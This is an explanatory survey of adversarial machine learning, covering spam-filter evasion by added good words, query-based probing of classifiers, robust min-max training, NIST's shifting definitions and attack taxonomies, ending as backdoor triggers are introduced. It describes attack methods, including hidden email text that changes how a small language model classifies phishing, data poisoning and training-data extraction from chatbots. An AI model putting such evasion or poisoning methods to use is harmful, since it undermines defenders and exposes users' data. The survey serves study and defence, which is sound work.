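# Adversarial machine learning: what the field studies, how NIST defines it, and how attacks and defences are categorised

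## What does adversarial machine learning study?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. For example, an attacker might word a spam email so that a filter lets it through, add false examples to the data from which a medical model learns, or question a chatbot until it repeats private text from its training data. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* divides the field's work into finding weaknesses in existing models and building methods that resist attack better.

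The field grew out of computer security, and much of its early work concerned spam. A spam filter with a four-word vocabulary is enough to show most of the basic ideas.

### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ (theta). Its input is a list of numbers called features. In a simple spam filter, the features record which words an email contains, and the parameters are weights, one for each word. Suppose a filter gives "free" a weight of +2.0 and "winner" a weight of +1.5, adds up the weights of the words it finds, and blocks any email that scores above 2.5. An email with both words scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. This kind of model is called a linear classifier because its score is a weighted sum of the features.

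The model learns its parameters from training data, here a large collection of emails that people have labelled "spam" or "legitimate". A loss function measures the model's error as a number, which is low when the output agrees with the label and higher the further it is off. Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training data. For most modern models, the search uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. The training program adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

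Some older methods need no search. Naive Bayes, long the standard technique for filtering spam, counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then sets the word's weight to the logarithm of the ratio. Words more common in legitimate mail get negative weights, such as −0.7 for "meeting" and −0.6 for "thanks" in the example filter.

All of this happens in the training stage. In the deployment stage, the parameters normally stay fixed and the model processes new, unlabelled inputs.

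### The assumption that an opponent breaks

Before deployment, developers test a model on labelled data that they kept out of training, and use its accuracy to predict how well it will perform in deployment. As Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, this prediction assumes that the training data, test data and deployment inputs all come from the same unknown probability distribution. The assumption holds fairly well for handwritten postcodes, since people do not change their handwriting to mislead the sorting machine.

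Spammers change their emails to get past filters. Suppose one adds "meeting" and "thanks" to the blocked message. The score falls from 3.5 to 2.2, which is under the threshold, so the message passes with its sales pitch intact. Either word alone would leave the score at 2.8 or 2.9, and the message would still be blocked. The spammer gets the message through without changing the filter's weights or causing an error in its calculation.

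In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained why this is worse than ordinary change in the data. Engineers already had learning methods that keep up with concept drift, the slow shift of data over time as fashions and vocabulary change. Those methods do not allow for changes that depend on the classifier. The spammer's choice of words depends entirely on the classifier, so if the filter had given "thanks" a positive weight, the spammer would have picked another word.

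A second weakness, present even without an attacker, is that test accuracy is an average over the kinds of input that commonly occur. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can therefore be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur and still score close to 100 percent. Few emails in any training set contain "free", "winner", "meeting" and "thanks" together, so misclassifying such an email barely lowers the filter's test accuracy. An attacker can exploit this by sending only emails of that kind.

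### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature the adversary changes has a cost, and each malicious message that gets through earns it a payoff. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, with an especially heavy penalty for blocking legitimate mail. The adversary therefore solves an optimisation problem. It finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the payoff. In the four-word filter, if each added word costs one unit, the lowest-cost way to evade detection costs two units. A spammer would make the changes if a delivered message were worth three units, but not if it were worth one.

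They then worked out the classifier's best reply. An ordinary naive Bayes filter scores the disguised four-word message by how often each of its words appears in spam. The adversary-aware filter finds every spam message that a rational spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. "Free" with "winner" is common in spam, and the four-word message is the easiest way to disguise that pair, so the evidence for spam goes up and the filter can block the message.

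One test collection in their experiments, Ling-Spam, held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a moderate penalty for false alarms, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 against the same attack and blocked no legitimate mail. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

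These results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter's weights, and that the spammer believes the filter is an ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of a simplified game in which the spammer added words, the filter's performance swung between two values throughout. As the spammer used more words that looked legitimate, those words came to look like spam. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they looked legitimate again.

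### What the attacker has to find out

A real spammer does not start out knowing the filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead asked how many test messages an attacker must send to find a disguise that gets spam through with few changes. Each test message is a query, and the attacker learns only whether the filter blocked or delivered it.

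Their formal version starts from a cost function *a*(*x*), which measures how far a message *x* departs from the one the spammer would ideally send. The target is the cheapest message that the filter *c* lets through:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a)=\min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

Here *c*(*x*) = 0 means that the filter passes *x*, and MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as learnable by an attacker if some procedure always finds a passing message with the minimal adversarial cost using only polynomially many queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

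The four-word filter shows how queries leak information. An attacker whose message scores 2.8 sees only that the filter blocks it. Adding "thanks" lowers the score to 2.2 and the message gets through, so the attacker can infer that "thanks" has a negative weight. The attacker can test every other word in the dictionary the same way, by adding it to a message that scores just above the threshold.

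Lowd and Meek proved that this approach is effective against linear classifiers. If the features are continuous quantities, an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier, using polynomially many queries. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The second result is more surprising, because they also proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, meaning that computer scientists believe it has no efficient general solution. The attacker avoids this difficulty because finding one message that gets through with few changes doesn't require learning the whole filter.

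Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which fits the weights directly to telling the two classes apart. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, after about 261,000 and 119,000 queries respectively. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000 but raised the changes to 34 and 12. No disguise needed more than one and a half times the minimum number of word changes. The method failed to start in 16 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 percent of the maximum entropy runs, though Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually recover by starting from a different pair of messages.

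Sending a quarter of a million test emails to disguise one message is inefficient. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek looked for a reusable list of legitimate-looking words that would get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter.

| What the attacker can do | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
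|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word lists, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Send queries, take the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Send queries, keep searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses in the first row came from comparing word frequencies in ordinary English with those in a spam archive. Picking dictionary words at random made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it. Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on the spammer's business. Sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the spammer then uses the list in ten million messages, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects a thousand accounts.

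The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, letting through 31 percent less spam, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because it gave very large weights to a number of words. A more accurate model can therefore be less resistant to attack.

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence among those they considered. Their attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. After retraining on 5,000 messages that included disguised spam, the filters again blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the spammer in that test did not respond to the retraining with a new list of words. Lowd and Meek assumed that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and they acknowledged that this was partly a hope.

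### Threat models

The table also shows why calling a filter "secure" means little without describing the attacker. A filter may be secure against somebody who is guessing but not against somebody who can make 60,000 queries. Researchers therefore specify a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot and colleagues define security partly in terms of this model, measuring a system against the goals and capabilities it was designed to withstand.

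In one possible threat model for the four-word filter, the attacker wants a particular advertisement delivered. The attacker does not know the weights but can send test messages, and can add words but cannot remove the sales pitch, because that would defeat the purpose of the message. Changing any of these assumptions changes the problem. For example, if the attacker can also mark messages as "not spam" in a mail program whose provider trains on such reports, the danger moves from the deployment stage to the training stage, and a defence that inspects incoming mail for suspicious wording may miss the attack.

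Assumptions about what an attacker can do often go out of date. For Lowd and Meek's spammer, each added word was a drawback because readers would see it. *Too salty to handle* (2025), a report by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes spammers who avoid this drawback by using an email's formatting code to make the added text invisible. The report covers monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025. One scam message posing as PayPal contained a hidden sentence saying that an order had arrived. Another, in English, contained hidden French words that confused the system's language detection. The good-word trick is more than twenty years old, but it can also work against filters of a kind that did not exist when Lowd and Meek described it. Talos found that a little hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, classified the intent of a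 phishing email.

### From spam filters to deep networks

In 2013 two research groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other including Christian Szegedy, showed that an attacker can use the gradient to change the input instead of the parameters. Szegedy's group made deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple calculations, misread images by changing the images too slightly for a person to notice. Attention to the subject rose so sharply that many later papers treated this work as the field's beginning.

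*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) argued that adversarial machine learning began before the research on deep networks. It dates the first work in the field proper to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mentions that researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes even earlier. By 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks into those on training and those on deployed models. Biggio and Roli also argued that researchers on deep networks were rediscovering phenomena that the security community had already explored, and were repeating old mistakes in testing defences.

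Deep networks changed the scale of the field. Everyone working on spam filtering expected an opponent, but deep networks went into cars, cameras, speech recognisers and medical software, whose designers had mostly worried about accuracy, and later into chatbots and the programs built on them. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years on attacks of this kind and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 papers on the whole field posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

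### What "robust to manipulation" means formally

With images there is no natural price per word, and the later literature mostly replaced Dalvi's costs with a hard limit on what the attacker may change. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training aims at the parameters with the lowest average loss:

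$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Robust training aims at the lowest average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is an input, such as an email or an image, and *y* is its correct label.
- 𝒟 is the distribution that produces the pairs of inputs and labels, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
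- θ is the model's parameters, which the defender chooses.
- *L* is the loss, the penalty for the model's output on that input.
- δ (delta) is the change the attacker makes, so that *x* + δ is the altered input.
- 𝒮 is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For images it is often every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget.

Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the defender first chooses one set of parameters, and the attacker then sees the finished model and picks the worst allowed change for each input separately. The defender therefore needs parameters that do well on average against all those attacks. Mądry and colleagues note that problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They also stress that if the loss stays small for every change in 𝒮, no allowed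 attack works, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The spam filter shows how the worst-case loss depends on 𝒮. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and consider the spam message that scores 3.5. Its ordinary loss is 0, because the filter blocks it. If 𝒮 allows the attacker to add one word, the best choice is "meeting", which lowers the score to 2.8, and the worst-case loss is still 0. If 𝒮 allows two words, the attacker can lower the score to 2.2, and the worst-case loss is 1. The filter is therefore robust on this message under the first threat model but not the second. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would block the message even with two added words, but a lower threshold also tends to block more legitimate mail.

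The formula is more pessimistic than Dalvi's game in two respects. Dalvi's adversary alters only spam, since honest senders have no reason to disguise their mail, but the maximum applies to every input, including legitimate mail. Dalvi's adversary also pursues its own interests and gives up when a disguise isn't worth the effort, while the attacker in the formula does as much damage as the budget allows. Assuming this stronger attacker gives a stronger guarantee where one can be obtained, but may be overcautious if real attackers make less effort.

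The formula also covers only part of the field, because its attacker changes inputs after training. Someone who corrupts the training data acts before θ exists, and someone who extracts private records from a model may never cause a wrong output. Even for altered inputs, the inner problem can be hard to solve. One can try every combination of four words, but not of the thousands of pixels a deep network takes as input, so researchers have to approximate.

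### What falls outside the field

All these cases involve a person who wants the system to fail or leak information. A filter that blocks a friend's email about a free ticket for a raffle winner has made a mistake, but nobody attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws from the subject, giving inaccuracy as their example. Whether a failure belongs to the subject depends more on its cause than on the flaw itself, so the four-word filter's blind spot was an ordinary inaccuracy until a spammer went looking for it.

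They also leave out attacks on the platform a model runs on, which they assign to traditional cybersecurity. Someone who steals an administrator's password and switches off the spam filter has exploited the mail server, and the same theft would have worked against a filter that didn't use machine learning. Adversarial machine learning concerns attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the system. An intruder can do both, for instance by breaking into a database to plant false training examples.

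Generative adversarial networks share little with adversarial machine learning except the word "adversarial". Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in 2014 to produce realistic images. One network generates synthetic images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Their training objective combines a minimum and a maximum, much like the objective used to train robust models, which adds to the confusion. But there is no attacker, because the same designer controls both networks and uses the contest to produce good images.

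## How does NIST define the field, and why do its definitions differ?

NIST has defined adversarial machine learning at least five times since 2019. In some of its texts the term means a field of study that includes defences, and in others it means only the attacks. NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and its guidance on AI is voluntary, but the wording matters because other organisations reuse it. Vassilev and colleagues wrote their terminology partly to inform future standards and practice guides.

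### A glossary that collects meanings

NIST's broadest collection of AI terms is a spreadsheet released in March 2023. In *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe how they compiled it to help organisations put trustworthy AI into practice, for example through NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. People from many disciplines use this voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, and the same word can mean different things to a statistician and a lawyer. The stated goal is therefore "not to declare one specific meaning" for each term but to make readers aware of several.

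Work began in early 2022. By May the compilers had defined about 150 terms, and by autumn the list had grown to about 500, with room for up to five definitions of each. The published list defines 511 terms and gives two or more definitions for 218 of them. "Accuracy" has five, including how close an estimate comes to the true value and the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct.

The compilers preferred NIST publications, international standards, textbooks and peer-reviewed papers, and used preprints, journalism, dictionaries and websites to fill gaps. They checked the definitions for technical accuracy, but most entries are quotations from cited sources, so two definitions of the same term can differ even when both are sound.

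The glossary is also unfinished. NIST released it in beta as part of a new online resource centre for AI, and on its *Glossary* page in July 2026, NIST was still promising a final release. NIST can change the online spreadsheet without issuing a new edition, so anyone who quotes an entry should give its date.

### One entry, two definitions

In the 2023 version of the spreadsheet, the entry for adversarial machine learning has two definitions, both of which describe an area of work.

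NIST credits one of its definitions to Leon Reznik's 2022 textbook *Intelligent Security Systems*. That definition describes the practice of designing algorithms that "can resist security challenges", studying what attackers can do, and understanding the consequences of their attacks.

The other definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2018 book by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Murat Kantarcioglu. It describes a field in which researchers study the vulnerabilities of machine learning "in adversarial settings" and develop techniques that make learning "robust to adversarial manipulation".

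Both definitions cover the spammer's added words and the adversary-aware spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues built. The Reznik definition focuses more on the attacker, so it plainly includes Lowd and Meek's work on how many test messages a spammer needs. The Vorobeychik definition starts from the model's weaknesses, whether or not anybody has exploited them yet. It also includes an aim for the field, which is close to what the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues measures.

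It also leaves out some attacks, as the formula does. "Manipulation" suggests that someone has altered an input or the training data, but a person can get private records out of a model without altering either, just by asking it ordinary questions.

The Reznik definition has a different gap, because its defensive part mentions only algorithms. A mail provider can make Lowd and Meek's attack much harder without changing the filter's algorithm, by limiting how many test messages an account can send.

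### How NIST came to quote itself

The definition in Reznik's book had appeared three years earlier in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft that NIST released for public comment as NISTIR 8269. The draft listed the same three parts in the same words, so Reznik almost certainly took the sentence from it.

Tabassi and colleagues cited an older source in their turn. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had defined the field as the design of learning algorithms "that can resist these sophisticated attacks", together with the study of attackers' capabilities and limitations. The sentence changed as it passed from one text to the next:

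| Text | What a design must resist | What to study about attackers | Further element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | "sophisticated attacks" | capabilities and limitations | none |
| Tabassi and colleagues, 2019 | "security challenges" | capabilities | consequences of attacks |
| Reznik, 2022, as NIST's glossary quotes it | "security challenges" | capabilities | consequences of attacks |
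| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025, executive summary | "security and privacy challenges" | capabilities | the properties that attackers try to violate |

Tabassi and colleagues included consequences because they built their draft on NIST's general guide to risk assessment. The guide covers threats, vulnerabilities and impacts, which they translated into attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier surveys had treated the outcome of an attack as part of what the attacker intended. They argued that the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, a spammer who wants one advertisement delivered may provoke the provider into using a stricter filter that blocks legitimate mail.

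The definition no longer mentions the attacker's limitations, which is a loss. In one case that Huang and colleagues studied, the attacker could send emails that a spam filter would later learn from, but could not control the victim's legitimate incoming mail. A defender needs to know both facts, because a threat model that listed only what attackers can do would make almost any system look impossible to defend.

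Changing "these sophisticated attacks" to "security challenges" made the sentence depend more on the text around it. In the 2011 paper, "these" refers to a passage about patient opponents who adapt their behaviour. Tabassi and colleagues used the vaguer phrase and restricted it in the sentences that follow, which say that attacks come from adversaries with "malevolent intentions" and that design flaws and biased data fall outside the subject. The glossary includes only the one sentence, without those restrictions.

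NIST withdrew the draft on 8 March 2023, the day it published a draft of the replacement. Three weeks later it approved the guide to the glossary, whose spreadsheet contains the withdrawn draft's definition under Reznik's name. Although two textbooks are cited for the term, only the Vorobeychik definition comes from an outside authority. The idea that the field includes defence still has independent support, because Huang and colleagues proposed it eight years before NIST's draft.

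### The definition that covers only attacks

The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 report defines adversarial machine learning as "Attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems." This definition leaves out both studying the attacks and defending against them. NIST's online computer security glossary repeats it and gives no other.

In the introduction to the same report, Vassilev and colleagues instead describe a field that "studies attacks" of this kind. The glossary entry is nearly the same sentence but leaves out the field and its study, so it defines the term as the attacks themselves. The executive summary adds the design of algorithms and systems that can withstand attacks, so it isn't restricted to algorithms as the Reznik definition is. It also mentions privacy by name.

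The rest of the report also uses both senses. The heading "Key Challenges in AML" makes sense if AML is a field. But a phrase near the front about managing the "risks associated with adversarial machine learning" must mean something that attackers do, since the risks come from attacks and not from research into them.

The glossary entry seems inconsistent with the report's aim of using terms as the research literature does, an aim NIST also stated for the 2023 edition. Huang and colleagues, Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu, and Biggio and Roli all use "adversarial machine learning" as the name of a field. But Vassilev and colleagues say they offer their definitions as a starting point, so the entry may just be imprecise.

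The entry's phrase "statistical, data-based nature" gives readers a way to distinguish these attacks from other computer crime, which is one advantage it has over the definitions in the 2023 spreadsheet.

### Definitions from security agencies

The attack sense was in use at NIST before 2025. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that helped to produce the 2019 draft, had a web page inviting people to read it. On a copy archived in December 2020, NCCoE wrote that malicious actors conduct adversarial machine learning "to undermine the capabilities of ML". It called the defensive side "ML security" and included in it the work of understanding the consequences of attacks, which the draft had made part of adversarial machine learning.

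A later page, NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term in both senses. The page first defines adversarial machine learning as a process of extracting information about how a system behaves, or of learning to manipulate its inputs to get a preferred outcome. A few paragraphs later, it gives the field definition from the 2019 draft. The first definition no longer mentions malicious actors, which makes it very broad. It would cover a traveller learning that an automatic passport gate works better if they take off their glasses.

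Other government agencies have also preferred the attack sense. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, issued in November 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines adversarial machine learning as "the exploitation of fundamental vulnerabilities in ML components", which include software, hardware, workflows and supply chains. Agencies such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published the guidelines. According to CISA (2023), they apply to all types of AI system and are mainly for the companies that provide them.

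### Why the definitions differ

The definitions differ partly because the texts have different purposes. Atherton and colleagues were collecting meanings, so disagreements between entries were useful information, whereas Vassilev and colleagues wanted a common language, which requires consistent definitions. Security agencies write for people who run systems and need a name for the threat, while researchers need a name for what they work on.

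The phrase "adversarial machine learning" can correctly be read in two ways. Huang and colleagues also described their subject as the study of effective learning techniques "against an adversarial opponent", which suggests machine learning that has to face an adversary. NCCoE's 2020 page uses the phrase for something the adversary carries out.

The remaining differences come from copying. The 2019 draft lists definitions for 104 terms, but adversarial machine learning is not among them, although it is in the title. Anyone who wanted a definition had to copy one from the introduction, and the wording varied with which sentence they chose and how much of it they kept.

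The ambiguity is usually harmless in conversation, because "we study AML" and "we defend against AML" are both easy to understand, but it can cause problems in rules and contracts. A company policy that forbids adversarial machine learning would stop attackers if the term means attacks, but it would also stop the company's own security researchers from testing its models if the term means the field. NCCoE's 2020 wording is a problem even when the term means attacks, because it requires malicious actors. That leaves out Lowd and Meek, who defeated two spam filters to study them, and most published attacks, which come from researchers like them.

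### Four test cases

Most of the definitions agree about a spammer who disguises a message. Harder cases separate them better:

- **An accidental error.** Snow covers part of a stop sign, and a car's camera misreads it.
- **Theft through queries.** Someone questions a chatbot until it repeats private text from its training data.
- **An artist's tool.** An illustrator uses a program that alters her pictures slightly before she posts them. A company copies the pictures without permission, and the image generator it trains on them learns the wrong associations.
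- **A break-in.** An intruder logs in to a server with a stolen password and copies the training data.

For the definitions that describe a field, the question is whether the case belongs to what the field studies.

| Definition | Accidental error | Theft through queries | Artist's tool | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reznik, in NIST's glossary | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Vorobeychik, in NIST's glossary | no | partly | yes | no |
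| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | no | yes | yes | no |
| NCCoE, 2020 | no | doubtful | only if she is malicious | no |
| NCCoE, later page | no | probably | yes | probably |
| US-UK guidelines | no | yes | yes | yes, if read literally |

All six definitions exclude the snow, because nobody put it there to fool the camera. NCCoE came closest to including it by saying that when a system is misled, adversarial machine learning "has likely been employed". That is poor advice for investigating a crash, because models make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Snow still matters to people who work on defences. Tabassi and colleagues defined robustness as correct and reliable performance under varied conditions, such as noisy, unfamiliar or manipulated data. Under that definition, a carmaker making its camera more robust has to deal with snow as well as vandals, so robustness is a broader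 subject than adversarial machine learning.

Theft through queries fits Vassilev and colleagues' entry well. A chatbot can repeat private text only because it learned from that text, so the thief is exploiting the data-based nature of the system. The US-UK guidelines also cover the case, because their list of effects includes extracting sensitive information about a model. The Vorobeychik definition partly covers it. The chatbot's tendency to repeat its training data is a vulnerability in an adversarial setting, but preventing the leak does not make learning robust to manipulation in any ordinary sense. NCCoE's 2020 wording fits worst, because the chatbot answers the next user as well as it did before, so the theft doesn't undermine its capabilities.

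The illustrator's program puts altered examples into a model's training data, as an attacker does when poisoning it. Five of the definitions clearly include her because they concern the technique or the conflict between the parties, but others depend on motive. NCCoE's 2020 page includes her only if she is a malicious actor, and she would probably say that she is protecting her work from a company that took it. In the 2019 draft, Tabassi and colleagues likewise attribute attacks to adversaries with malevolent intentions.

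Motive works badly as part of a technical definition, because engineers who find altered pictures in a training set can't tell from the pictures who altered them or why. The method that removes the illustrator's changes would also remove a saboteur's. It is simpler to use "attacker" for anyone working against the model's owner, and to argue separately about who is in the right. A court or a company deciding how to respond would still want to know why somebody altered the data.

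An intruder who breaks in with a stolen password gets the same kind of data as someone who extracts it by questioning a chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues define the field by how the data is taken rather than by what is taken, so under their definition the break-in is ordinary cybercrime. Their separate entry for "privacy compromise" is worded less carefully. It covers unauthorised access to restricted information in an AI system, including training data, and only its opening words, "In the AML context", exclude the break-in.

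The Reznik definition leaves it unclear whether an attack that uses a stolen password counts as adversarial machine learning. A stolen password is a security challenge, but no learning algorithm can be designed to resist one. The 2019 draft, where the definition first appeared, came closer to including such attacks. Tabassi and colleagues listed "data access" among the attacks on training, because an attacker who has the training data can build a copy of the model and practise on it. They suggested defending against this with ordinary access control, such as encryption.

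The US-UK guidelines cover the break-in if their list of components is read literally, since a server is hardware that runs software. The drafters probably did not intend this, because they introduce the term by saying that AI systems face new types of vulnerability as well as existing threats, and stolen passwords are not new. NCSC, the British agency behind the guidelines, draws the line more clearly in *Principles for the security of machine learning*, which separates "traditional" cyber attacks from those that exploit a system's algorithms and workflows. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, NCSC makes a similar distinction in a paper on attacks against machine learning.

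No single definition handles all four cases and also includes defence, but the glossary entry and executive summary of Vassilev and colleagues' report do so together. The glossary entry's test excludes the stolen password, and the executive summary adds defensive work. Combined, they define the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and the design of systems that can withstand those attacks.

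### The trouble with "attack"

That combined definition relies on the word "attack", which the 2025 glossary does not define separately. The 2023 spreadsheet does, and its leading definition, taken from the withdrawn draft, is "Action targeting a learning system to cause malfunction."

This works for the spammer, whose message makes the filter give a wrong answer, but it works badly for attacks on privacy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular patient's record was used to train a medical model. The attacker submits the record and looks at how confident the model is, because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. The model works as its designers intended, returning a correct diagnosis and an accurate confidence score, but the attacker may now know that the patient was treated at a certain clinic.

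Leaking information can reasonably be called a malfunction when a chatbot recites somebody's private emails, because no developer wants it to do that. The label is much less convincing for the medical model, where the output that exposes the patient is the same output that a doctor would want. If even a correct diagnosis can count as a malfunction, the word means little more than something the owner regrets.

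The definition's age probably explains the problem. Tabassi and colleagues cite Barreno, Nelson and colleagues' 2006 paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, whose examples include intrusion detectors and spam filters. Attacks that matter for such systems usually cause errors. Three of its authors also worked on the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, who say their original classification of attacks had no place for privacy violations. They added a category for these and discussed them separately, calling them "qualitatively different" from attacks that cause wrong or useless outputs.

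The mismatch had appeared by 2019, when Tabassi and colleagues defined an attack as something that causes malfunction but, in the same list, defined several attacks that need not cause any. One of them, the "confidentiality attack", is meant to reveal a model's characteristics or information about its training data.

Vassilev and colleagues avoid the problem by defining each kind of harm separately. They define an "integrity violation" as an attacker forcing the system to perform badly against its intended objectives, and a "privacy compromise" as an attacker gaining access to restricted information. The second definition does not require the system to malfunction.

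The 2023 spreadsheet also has a better general definition of attack, in the column next to the one about malfunction. It comes from NIST's computer security glossary and covers malicious activity that attempts to "collect, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information or the resources of a system. Because it includes "collect", it covers the person who extracted a patient's secret by querying the medical model, whom the malfunction definition leaves out. The malfunction definition counts the illustrator as an attacker because her pictures make the image generator fail, but under the glossary definition it is again unclear whether she counts, since her activity may not be malicious.

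## How are attacks on learning systems categorised?

Barreno and colleagues proposed an influential early scheme in 2006 and expanded it in 2010. They sorted attacks by influence, security violation and specificity.

Influence separates causative attacks, which alter a model's training, from exploratory attacks, which leave the training alone and exploit weaknesses the model already has. The security violation can be to integrity, when hostile input gets in, or to availability, when the system shuts out harmless input. Specificity is about whether the attacker cares about one particular input or will settle for any. The three properties vary independently, so there are eight classes, and a spam filter can suffer all of them:

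| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, integrity | A spammer adds "meeting" and "thanks" to one advertisement | A spammer tries many advertisements and sends whichever gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | A rival sends a salesman a message full of spam words, and the filter blocks his reply because it quotes them | Someone starts a chain letter full of spam words, and the filter blocks everybody who forwards it |
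| Causative, integrity | A spammer marks copies of one advertisement as "not spam" until the filter learns to pass it | A spammer marks every kind of spam as "not spam" |
| Causative, availability | A rival sends spam containing the words of a competitor's expected bid, so that the filter learns to block the bid | An attacker sends spam stuffed with everyday words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |

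In this scheme, integrity corresponds to a detector's missed threats and availability to its false alarms. This distinction suits spam filters and intrusion detectors, but not a road-sign classifier, which chooses among dozens of signs, none of them hostile. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit is neither a missed threat nor a false alarm. The scheme also leaves out what the attacker knows, although the number of words Lowd and Meek's spammers needed depended heavily on their knowledge.

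### Attacks, defences and consequences

For NIST's 2019 draft, Tabassi and colleagues drew on thirteen earlier papers, two of them by Barreno's group, and built a hierarchy with branches for attacks, defences and consequences. They classified attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge. The target is the point where the attacker intervenes, which may be the physical scene in front of a sensor, the digital data the sensor produces, the model, or the physical action that follows. For example, sticking tape on a road sign attacks the physical scene, while editing the camera's image file attacks the digital data.

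Tabassi and colleagues divided attack techniques by phase. In the training phase, an attacker may poison the data, tamper with the learning algorithm, or get hold of the training data. In the testing phase, which in this draft includes ordinary use, the attacker may alter inputs to evade the model or query it to learn about its parameters or data. They treated poisoning as another name for Barreno's causative attacks, and testing-phase attacks as another name for exploratory ones. The match isn't exact, because someone who copies the training data to build a practice model acts in the training phase but doesn't influence the training.

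Consequences have a separate branch because the same attack can have different results under different defences. If vandals make a car's camera misread a stop sign, a car that relies only on the camera will drive through the junction, but one that also checks a map will stop.

The draft also ranks integrity violations by severity. The mildest only lowers the model's confidence in its answer. The next causes any wrong answer, the third causes a wrong answer that the attacker chose, and the most severe causes a chosen wrong answer for a chosen input.

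Treating consequences as a separate dimension makes sense for assessing risk, but it is awkward for naming attacks, because you can't identify the consequence without knowing which defences were in place. The 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues drops this dimension and sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do, whether or not the attack succeeds.

### One backdoor on five dimensions

The 2025 report classifies attacks along five dimensions, which are the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For example, these dimensions can be used to classify a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

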